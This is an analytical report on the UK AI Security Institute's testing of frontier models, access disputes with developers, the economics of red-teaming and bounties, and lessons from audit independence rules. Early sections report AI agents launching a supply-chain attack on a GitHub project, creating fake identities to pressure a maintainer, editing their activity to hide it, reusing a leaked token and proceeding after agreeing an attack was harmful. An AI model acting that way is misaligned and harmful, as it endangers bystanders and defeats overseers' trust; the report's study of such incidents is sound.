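| 23 October | The institute and Anthropic publish separate analyses of Mythos 5 |

### An accident in the institute's own tests

In late July the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent can practise hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6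 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people build into their own. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

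The report embarrassed the institute as well as the companies. In it, the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed for watching the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the rules. The institute had also never told the agents what not to do online.

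OpenAI (2026) published its own account on the same day. The institute had told the company about the incident only the day before, which left little time to argue over wording. OpenAI did not dispute the findings. It added that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token that the other company's agent had left in public view, and that the model had made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI stressed that the agents had received no explicit rules about using the internet and that the tests did not reflect ordinary use of its products, points the institute also made in its report.

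OpenAI also announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It had good reason to, since Irregular, the private testing firm, had accidentally connected OpenAI's models to the internet, and one of them attacked a real website because its address matched that of a fictional target. But a company that decides how a government may test its models can prevent findings it would dislike without asking anyone to change a report.

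The August report shows that the institute discloses some unwelcome news, though in this case it had little choice. The agents had dealt with strangers on a public website, and GitHub had to help remove what they left behind, so someone else could have made the incident public if the institute had not.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

A finding that only the institute and the developer know about is a harder test of the relationship, because the two could agree not to publish it. The institute's post of 28 September comes closer to this case, since the attacks it describes took place only in simulations. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack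 in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI made the finding possible by giving the institute the model before its public release. In its own, more favourable safety overview, OpenAI reports that its alignment tests found Astra less prone overall to breaking security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, gives figures from one simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. However, Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

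Both results can be right because OpenAI counted misbehaviour across tens of thousands of tasks, while the institute examined one dangerous situation. In that situation, the newer model was more than four times as likely to attack, which readers could not have learned from the overall claim alone.

The post was probably less risky for the institute than it looks. Socket was already describing the institute's supply-chain test in early September, so the main result seems to have been public about three weeks before the institute wrote about it on its site.

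### Two analyses of Mythos 5

In October the institute tried to explain why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. It recreated the exercise in simulation and gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far. The researchers either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes. They also edited the summary repeatedly to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 did not attack any less often. It frequently agreed that the attack would cause harm and then went ahead.

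The model's written reasoning often concluded that the target was simulated. The researchers never saw it make the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a target was real, which should sometimes have happened if the model were simply confused. They concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model carry on with its task.

That conclusion was awkward for Anthropic because a developer's obvious defence is that its model treated the people involved as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

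Anthropic had already said it planned to examine the institute's transcripts, and it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as the institute's report. Its researchers restarted several models from one point in the July transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic did its analysis independently, although Kumari calls the work a joint review.

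Anthropic confirmed the worst of the institute's findings with a damaging figure of its own. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could detect the tests. This matters to customers because better training should carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on detecting a test might not.

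Anthropic also emphasised that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. This may well be true, but the institute had deliberately switched the filters off.

A report that a model is a skilled hacker can work as an advertisement, but a model that attacks bystanders after reading that they are real is much harder to sell, particularly to businesses that want agents to follow instructions. Anthropic also had more to lose than usual because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some people still doubt that such findings hurt the companies. After the August disclosure, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were.

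### How the institute lost access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. US testing bodies had received it beforehand, but the UK institute had not. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access.

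The second loss of access involved both companies. On 24 September, two days after they launched their next models, Politico reported that the White House had asked them not to share those models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested Astra before its public release earlier that month, so either the US agencies had finished with Astra in time or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by the time it published its article.

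Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. They count from Politico's report to The Telegraph's report of 11 October, so the institute may have been without the models for longer. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He did not name them all, as The Indian Express pointed out, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The public still doesn't know whether the institute received Mythos 5.1.

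The companies had already launched the three models of 22 September, so the institute could probably have used the ordinary versions like any customer. But it could not have warned anyone before release, and it would have had to test with the filters on.

### Washington's part in the dispute

Most of the evidence suggests that the institute did not lose access as punishment for its findings, although the timing of the first refusal looks suspicious. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute disclosed what Mythos 5 had done. But by Anthropic's account, it excluded every organisation outside the US, and it kept cooperating with the institute over the July transcripts. The later request also covered OpenAI, whose model had taken only two of the 19 actions, and it reportedly came from the White House.

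The US government had also intervened before the institute found anything. According to Kumari, it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 in June on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. ITPro cites a Financial Times report that quoted British officials who saw the Mythos 5.1 decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

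None of this rules out a mixed motive. De Zoete was repeating Anthropic's own explanation, which leaves open whether the company chose to keep Mythos 5.1 in the US or Washington wanted it to. If Anthropic was annoyed with the institute, it might also have agreed more quickly to a restriction it would otherwise have resisted, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

The dispute is much stronger evidence of dependence. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and the British government's memoranda with both companies did not prevent the gap. Its access now depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies' goodwill, so a developer that wants to cooperate may be unable to. The institute therefore gains less by pleasing a company that does not make the final decision, but it has a new reason to avoid annoying Washington.

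The Astra report appeared four days after Politico's story, while the institute's access was still in doubt. Publishing then probably harmed the institute less than it might seem, because a gentler report about OpenAI would hardly have persuaded the White House. Still, an institute desperate to regain access might have waited.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should do more work that does not require early access, such as developing Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard and helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers. That would make the institute harder to shut out. But all three reports described here relied on models with their cyber filters switched off, and Mythos 5 was never on general sale. Without privileged access, the institute would be freer to criticise the companies but would have found far fewer problems.

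### Findings that remain unpublished

The three reports are evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which the institute withholds any finding its partners would dislike. They can't show how often it withholds findings, because an outsider would need a list of everything the institute found, and the institute decided early on not to publish its detailed results.

For a long time the UK institute published very little about named models. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, the institute had evaluated 22 models for a study that did not name them, and had published detailed evaluations of two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It became more open in 2026, with posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and the reports on Astra and Mythos 5.

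These posts are mostly about the same two American companies. As of late October 2026, the titles and summaries on the institute's blog also named Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but no Google models. Google DeepMind's models may have behaved better, their results may be inside posts that cover several models, or the institute may have given the results privately to the company and the government. Google's wide agreement with Britain is unlikely to explain the absence by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements too. Readers cannot tell from what the institute has published whether it treats its partners equally.

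### The October plan for best practice

On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed the new tests, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. In it, AISI explains how it will work with industry and others to develop the technical practices it considers most urgent. It does not intend to make these practices compulsory.

The US centre acted on a similar idea in October, when it and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. Members of a NIST consortium commented on them.

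The main argument for working this way is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules alone. The institute learned in July that its precautions had fallen behind the models, even though it had already published guidance on isolating agents during tests. Developers run far more agents than the institute does and have had their own accidents, so they know about failures that a government author would miss. Voluntary practices can also be changed quickly. A law based on what testers considered normal in June 2026 might have allowed the open internet access that caused problems a month later. Developers are also more likely to change what they do if they helped write the text.

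The objection is that developers will help write the standard by which the institute later judges them. They have an interest in favouring practices that they already follow or can easily adopt, and the institute has an interest in keeping them involved. OpenAI's plan to bring together national institutes, testers and other developers to discuss high-risk evaluations could have a similar effect on the tests themselves. The result might be a sensible document that requires little of anyone and that ministers cite as a reason not to legislate.

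Careless developers can also ignore a voluntary practice, though they most need to follow it. On 13 October, the day after the institute published its plan, Reuters reported on an open letter by around 400 scientists from 34 countries. According to Kumari, they argued that voluntary commitments by industry might not be enough and called for industry-wide containment standards, independent oversight and a registry of serious incidents.

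The institute could answer part of this criticism without new powers. It could publish a draft of each practice before developers comment, then list the changes they asked for and which ones it accepted. Developers could still refuse to follow the final version, but the institute could report which companies follow it, so their customers and Parliament would know.

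## Who pays for the testing and who gains from it

The UK AI Security Institute's advice on best practice is free to developers, and its red-teaming appears to be free too. The institute intends the companies to benefit, and its *About* page lists helping top AI companies improve their safety and security as part of its work. Whether it is fair to criticise this as unpaid quality assurance depends on how much the public gets for its money and whether the companies would otherwise have paid for the same tests.

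### What goes in and what comes out

Taxpayers pay for the institute's staff, computing and any outside contractors. The developer contributes access and its engineers' time. Neither OpenAI nor the institute has published how many hours the company's engineers spent on their joint work in 2025. Assuming each engineer costs the company £750,000 a year, two engineers spending a quarter of their time on such work for three months would cost it about £94,000. The bill would grow if many governments wanted to test the same models. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank CEPA, raises the prospect of companies facing a patchwork of overlapping national tests.

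An engagement has four main outputs, and they benefit different people.

| Output | What the developer gains | What the public gains | Kind of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired safeguards | A better product, and less to spend on finding flaws | Protection from misuse, including for people who never use the product | Both |
| Methods and software | Free use of whatever the institute publishes | The same, for rival developers, academics and other governments | Mostly public |
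| Knowledge inside government | Officials who understand what it can reasonably do | Better-informed decisions about risks and rules | Mostly public |
| Credibility | A government body to name in system cards and announcements | Some guidance for buyers, if the company describes the tests fairly | Mostly private |

AISI has released free tools such as Transect, which helps testers follow what an AI agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once its estimates are precise enough. A university or a small developer can use both without contacting AISI. The attacks and test questions that AISI keeps secret help only the people it shares them with.

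Those people include officials. The AI Security Institute explains in a job advert for its *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks companies' safeguards, that the team gives its findings to developers, key UK officials and other governments. Tests of capabilities can help a wider audience. The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely, as The Star reports. Anthropic had not made the model public, so most people who defend computer networks could not try it themselves.

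Credibility is the benefit of joint testing that a company can most easily keep for itself. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and it listed wider adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two governments. Private testers sell something similar. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A government institute's name is probably worth more in a model card than Gray Swan's, partly because a developer cannot buy it.

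### The price of three months' work

No institute has published what an engagement costs, but the UK institute publishes its salaries. Its red-team job advert lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Each salary is made up of a base and a technical allowance, and the institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base.

Suppose four people work full-time for three months, or one person-year in total. One is a lead at Level 6, two are at Level 5 and one is at Level 4, all in the middle of their pay bands. The lead earns £130,000, which is within the £105,000 to £145,000 that the AI Security Institute's *Sub Team Lead* advert offers for a comparable post. The four salaries come to £440,000 a year and the pensions to about £71,000, so three months cost £128,000. Managers, offices and security might add half as much again, bringing the total to £192,000, and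 computing might add another £50,000, bringing it to £242,000. Both additions are guesses. The estimate leaves out employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax that the government would be paying to itself.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Estimated public cost |
|---|---|
| None | £242,000 |
| Two people at Level 4 instead of the team of four | £128,000 |
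| Six people at Level 6 | £391,000 |
| Overheads equal to the whole staff cost | £306,000 |
| 700,000 hours of chip time at £1 an hour | £892,000 |
| Whole institute budget of £66 million shared among 100 technical staff | £660,000 |

Computing could therefore cost much more than the people. OpenAI used the 700,000 hours to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and there is no sign that the institute does anything on that scale for one client. The last line is too high for a typical engagement, since the institute's budget also pays for grants, long-term research and many other things. But an engagement does depend on tools and training that someone has already paid for, which let the team work quickly.

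Government contracts for related work suggest that the estimate is about right. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's register of contracts, and a DSIT (2024) notice give these prices:

| Work | Period | Price | Equivalent for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of models with human experts | February to May 2024 | £160,750 | £140,000 |
| Gray Swan: tests of hacking ability and agent safeguards | June to October 2024 | £440,000 | £330,000 |
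| Pattern Labs: attacks and protections for the institute's safeguards team | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,875 | £150,000 |
| Faculty: a map of the safeguards of selected closed AI systems | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 | £190,000 |

The contracts are not exactly equivalent to an engagement. Pattern Labs, for example, was to supply a stream of reports, code and data and meet an institute researcher once a week, according to PublicTechnology and Contracts Finder, while Faculty was contracted to map defences, according to Contracts Finder. The government also pays outsiders to build tests. A contract to administer the institute's evaluation fund was worth £2.3 million over about five months, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

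Some of this public money helps train contractors, who can then sell their skills to developers, as Gray Swan does. Companies could then more easily pay for their own testing later, though taxpayers would have paid for part of the contractors' training.

### What a company would pay

A private firm would probably charge a developer more than the institute spends. One supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2026) for British public bodies lists £1,600 a day for AI penetration testing, £1,800 for a red-team engagement and £2,000 for AI consultancy. In Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024), conventional red-teaming costs £1,400 a day, with discounts for larger jobs.

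Four people working 60 days each at £1,600 to £2,000 a day would cost between £384,000 and £480,000, before computing. The institute's equivalent cost is £192,000, or about £800 a day. A developer that would otherwise have hired such a firm therefore saves roughly twice what the institute spends. The saving could be larger, because these are prices for ordinary security consultants, and few people can break the best-defended AI systems.

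Bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who find flaws, look cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, about £37,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000, about £26,000, for each new universal jailbreak. An earlier round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000. The £242,000 engagement costs about as much as six or seven of OpenAI's bounties, or nine of Anthropic's largest.

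Bounties would have been far cheaper than the engagement if the institute found two universal jailbreaks in three months, but the engagement would have been the better deal if it found ten. OpenAI did not disclose how many of the institute's 2025 reports described universal jailbreaks. Some described other flaws, which the bounty does not cover.

A bounty also costs little because most participants earn nothing. HackerOne, which ran one such contest, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. Paying every participant for ten hours at £200 an hour, the hourly equivalent of £1,600 a day, would have cost £678,000.

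The rewards OpenAI offers may also be a poor guide to what it pays. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the company might keep costs down by accepting few findings in its general safety programme. The post considers robust systems a likelier reason for low payouts, but notes that outsiders cannot check because OpenAI does not disclose which findings it accepts.

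Bounties also give the public less of the information it needs. Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic may use whatever participants submit indefinitely, but they need its consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. An independent researcher who wins the bounty and helps repair the product therefore cannot brief a minister on how it failed unless the company consents.

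### Why companies may test too little

The main economic argument for publicly funded testing is that misuse harms people who are not the developer's customers, which economists call an externality. Someone who falls ill in a biological attack has no contract with the company whose chatbot helped the attacker, and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If the link becomes known, the company will lose some money and reputation, but usually much less than the victims lose.

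Suppose a successful attack would do £1 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear one per cent, or £10 million, in lawsuits and lost business. A £242,000 test is worth buying for society if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least one in 4,100. If the developer had to pay and considered only its own losses, the test would be worth buying only if it lowered that chance by at least one in 41. The developer would not buy a test whose effect fell between those two figures, even though society would benefit from it.

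The figures are invented, and they assume that nobody else would have found the flaw. If there were a three-in-four chance that the company or a private tester would have found it in time, the engagement would have to lower the risk four times as much, by about one in 1,000, to justify its cost. That is still a small reduction, so even fairly weak evidence that the institute prevents serious misuse could justify its spending. The same engagement might be a waste of money if it targeted less dangerous misuse, such as help with petty fraud.

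Others have made parts of this case, mostly without the economics. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that companies hurrying to build more capable AI can neglect protection against real risks, so government has to help assess and reduce them. Sunak has called checking companies' work "the job of democratic institutions". When the UK government set up its institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that developers' own research followed no common standard of quality. It also claimed that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

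The last point is strong for tests that need secret knowledge. A private firm can hire excellent hackers, but they cannot use secret intelligence about a foreign weapons programme. CEPA also cites the institutes' access to security information, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". But much of the published red-teaming, such as finding a path around a filter, does not obviously need secret knowledge.

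The externality argument suggests that society may want more testing than companies would buy, but it doesn't establish that taxpayers should pay for it. A government could instead require developers to buy independent tests, make them liable for more of the damage, or charge them for the institute's work. Public funding is the easiest option while the institute has no legal powers.

### Whether free testing replaces paid testing

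If a developer cuts its own testing because the institute tests for free, the public gets less additional testing than it pays for. Suppose the institute provides 240 days of testing and the developer cancels 120 days it would otherwise have bought. Safeguards then get only 120 extra days, and each extra day costs taxpayers about £1,600 in staff and overheads, the same as a private tester's list price. If the developer cancelled 240 days, the institute would be paying for testing the company would have bought anyway, though officials would still learn something.

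The published evidence shows little sign of a cut on that scale. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's biological work in 2025 was in addition to more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. Those hours are over two and a half times the 1,920 in the four-person engagement, and would cost about £1 million at £1,600 a day. OpenAI later hired four private organisations to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their bounties since they began working with the institutes.

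This makes complete displacement unlikely, but partial displacement remains possible. The companies might have spent even more without government help, because their models became more dangerous over the same period. A developer could also move its own testers from biology to another subject once it knew the institute was covering biology. That would benefit users if the other subject needed the attention, but it would be hard for an outsider to detect. The companies' testing budgets would help show how much displacement occurred, particularly if they included what had been planned before each engagement began.

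The other objection is that free testing favours the few companies that receive it. The red-team advert lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the recipients of its findings. A smaller competitor might have to spend £384,000 or more on comparable tests, and still could not cite a government institute's testing in its announcements. The institute has good reason to focus on the most capable models, since they can do the most damage. But it could reduce the large companies' advantage by publishing more of its methods once they are safe to share, and by offering the same tests to any developer whose model reaches a stated level of danger.

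Both are standard objections to any subsidy, but few named critics seem to have applied them to the institutes. The better-known criticism is that the tests do too little for the public. In *Safety first?*, written before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that the British government's AI institute was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted more attention to the particular settings in which people use AI.

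### The companies' gifts to the Alignment Project

Developers also contribute money and computing power to the Alignment Project, which the UK institute runs. The project began in July 2025 and pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. It started with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies.

Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic joined at the same time. The government announced no amount for Anthropic's contribution, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes as computing. Credits probably cost the companies that donate them less than their face value.

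The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Microsoft an undisclosed amount in February 2026. Together with other new backers, they brought the total to over £27 million, about a fifth of which came from OpenAI. If the total includes all of Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon together supplied almost 40 per cent of it, before counting anything from Microsoft or Anthropic.

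OpenAI's gift would pay for 23 engagements at £242,000 each, so the company has probably given the British programme more than the institute has spent on testing OpenAI's safeguards. But the gift goes to researchers elsewhere, so it does not reimburse the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the recipients, who include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. Their results should be useful to anyone who builds AI, including the donors.

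The institute received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence this process and only increases the number of projects that can receive grants. An American charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the gift. These are sensible protections against a donor choosing its favourite researchers.

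They do less about the institute's own interest in keeping a donor happy. Zico Kolter has been on the project's advisory board since the launch, when Transformer identified him as a member of OpenAI's board. The government gave only his university post in its two announcements. There is no evidence that he influenced a grant or that the gift affected a test, but the government should have told readers about the connection when OpenAI became a donor.

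The sums are also too small to give the companies much influence over the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's gift equals about eight per cent of the institute's budget for one year. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the £27 million total "a rounding error" beside the money going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the government took the effort. In February the institute promised a second round of applications for the summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* site described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

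### Regulators that charge fees

Many public bodies charge the companies they oversee. Levies on financial firms fund Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies to review their applications. Such fees spare taxpayers a cost that the industry creates. They can also make an agency dependent on the industry's money, a long-standing complaint about the FDA's fees.

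A fee would suit the institute less well under its present arrangements. A bank cannot legally operate without authorisation, so it pays the levy even if it dislikes the regulator's last report. A developer that dislikes the institute's report can stop sharing models, and it could also stop paying if it funded the tests. Readers of a system card might also give the institute's tests less weight, because they would know the company had paid for them.

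A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid most of this, if they owed it whether or not the institute tested them that year. Ten engagements at £242,000 would cost £2.4 million, a small sum for companies of this size. But a levy would need a law. Without a law, a fee would be more like auditing, where companies pay the firms that check their accounts and can replace those firms.

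## What financial auditing shows about advising the firms one audits

Audit firms check the accounts that companies show to investors, and the companies pay them to do it. Many audit firms also sell the same clients non-audit services, such as tax advice and computer systems. An auditor who has to judge figures from an accounting system they helped build is in a similar position to a red team that has to attack a safeguard it helped design. Auditing has detailed rules for this situation, and researchers have published more than a hundred studies on whether non-audit services make audits worse.

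### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. It had hidden losses and debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

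Some of the other services concerned the partnerships themselves. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million, on top of normal audit fees, for advice on the partnerships known as LJM and Chewco. An Andersen auditor who objected to Enron's treatment of these partnerships would have been criticising colleagues' advice. Andersen staff also destroyed Enron documents as the SEC, the American markets regulator, began investigating. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

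The Enron case does not prove that consulting fees corrupted the audit, because the $25 million a year that Andersen earned from the audit alone was already a good reason to keep Enron happy. But the case convinced Congress that auditors should not sell certain services to the companies they audit.

### What auditors may not do for a client

The SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) decides under its Rule 2-01 whether an auditor is independent. An auditor fails the general test if it cannot judge the client's affairs objectively, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it cannot, so an honest auditor can still fail. According to SEC (2021), the SEC first considers whether a relationship or service would create a shared or conflicting interest between the auditor and the client, put the auditor in the position of auditing its own work, make it act as the client's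 manager or employee, or make it the client's advocate. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) notes that the SEC has since amended other parts of the rule but left the general test unchanged.

Under Section 201 of the US Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, an auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit. The auditor also may not manage the client, recruit its executives, act as its broker or investment banker, or provide legal services or expert services unrelated to the audit. The SEC's rules under this section took effect on 6 May 2003, according to FindLaw.

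The bans on bookkeeping, systems design, valuation, actuarial work and internal auditing do not apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover the results of the work. The actuarial rule also lets an auditor help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind a figure, but the auditor may not work out the figure that goes into the accounts.

The client's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, must approve in advance any services that remain legal. A narrow exception covers small jobs that nobody recognised as non-audit services at the time. Tax advice is the main service Congress did not ban, and Journal of Accountancy notes that auditors can still provide it with the committee's approval. Companies must also disclose what they pay their auditor, divided into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees, so that investors can judge the relationship.

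Rule 2-01 covers people as well as services. The partner who leads an audit must step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. A member of the audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm may not influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. An audit partner also may not receive pay for selling other services to a company they audit.

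The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) applies to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of banned services is longer than the American one and includes most tax work, although member states may allow some of it when the effect on the accounts is negligible. It also bans auditors from designing a client's internal controls or risk management procedures for financial information, the work in either set of rules that most resembles designing a safeguard.

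The EU also limits how much an auditor can earn from the non-audit services it may still sell to a company it audits. Once the auditor has sold these services for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over those years. A company that paid €9 million, €10 million and €11 million for its audits could buy at most €7 million of other services from its auditor in the following year. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor 108 per cent of the audit fee for other services.

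Another European rule limits an auditor's dependence on a single client. If one company provides more than 15 per cent of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the danger with the company's audit committee, which considers whether a second auditor should review the work. If the share stays that high, the auditor can continue for at most two more years. This rule would not have applied to Andersen. Its Houston partners depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did, but Enron's $52 million in fees was well under one per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue.

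### Why advice could improve an audit

The case for letting auditors advise their clients is that they learn things they can use in the audit. Researchers call this knowledge spillover. An accountant who has spent a month on a company's tax affairs knows where its profits come from and which of its estimates are doubtful. Another auditor would have to discover this from scratch and might miss it.

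*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) sets this benefit against several threats to independence. Auditors may want to protect their income from the client, come to trust its managers too much, or promote its position to others. There is also a self-review threat, which is that auditors judge their own earlier work less critically than a stranger's. This can happen even if they don't mean to deceive anyone, because the assumptions that led to a mistake can also keep them from noticing it.

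The economist Linda DeAngelo's standard definition of audit quality makes the trade-off clear. It is the chance that an auditor finds an error and also reports it:

quality = P(finds the error) × P(reports it, once found)

Suppose an auditor that sells no advice finds 60 per cent of serious errors and reports 90 per cent of those it finds, or 54 per cent of all serious errors. A second auditor, which also advises its clients, finds 75 per cent but reports only 72 per cent of those, which is also 54 per cent of the total. A study that compared the two would find no difference in quality, even though the second auditor knows more and is less independent. Most researchers who study real audits can observe only this combined result.

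### The evidence from fees

The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in November 2000, required American companies to disclose their auditors' fees from early the next year. The disclosures gave researchers their first good data on the American market. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first few months of filings, from 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95 per cent of these companies bought other services from their auditor, and those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. The SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients bought such services.

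The researchers looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits within the accounting rules, which an independent auditor should discourage. One sign is a profit that exactly matches analysts' forecasts or beats them by a cent per share, because a company about to miss its forecast by a cent has a strong reason to adjust its profit upward. A typical company's chance of matching or just beating the forecast was 8 per cent higher if its share of other fees was in the highest quarter rather than the lowest.

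Companies that bought more advice also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in, and the discretionary part is whatever a statistical model of its industry cannot explain. But spending on advice was not linked to whether a company just beat its own previous year's profit. Karen Nelson thought this was because investors cared more about forecasts at the time. That is plausible, but she offered the explanation after seeing the result.

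A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* They adjusted accruals for each company's performance, because unusually good or bad years produce unusual accruals even without manipulation. According to Quick and colleagues, fees were still linked to the overall size of accruals, but not to accruals that raised profits, which are the ones a manager trying to impress investors would want. The study also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

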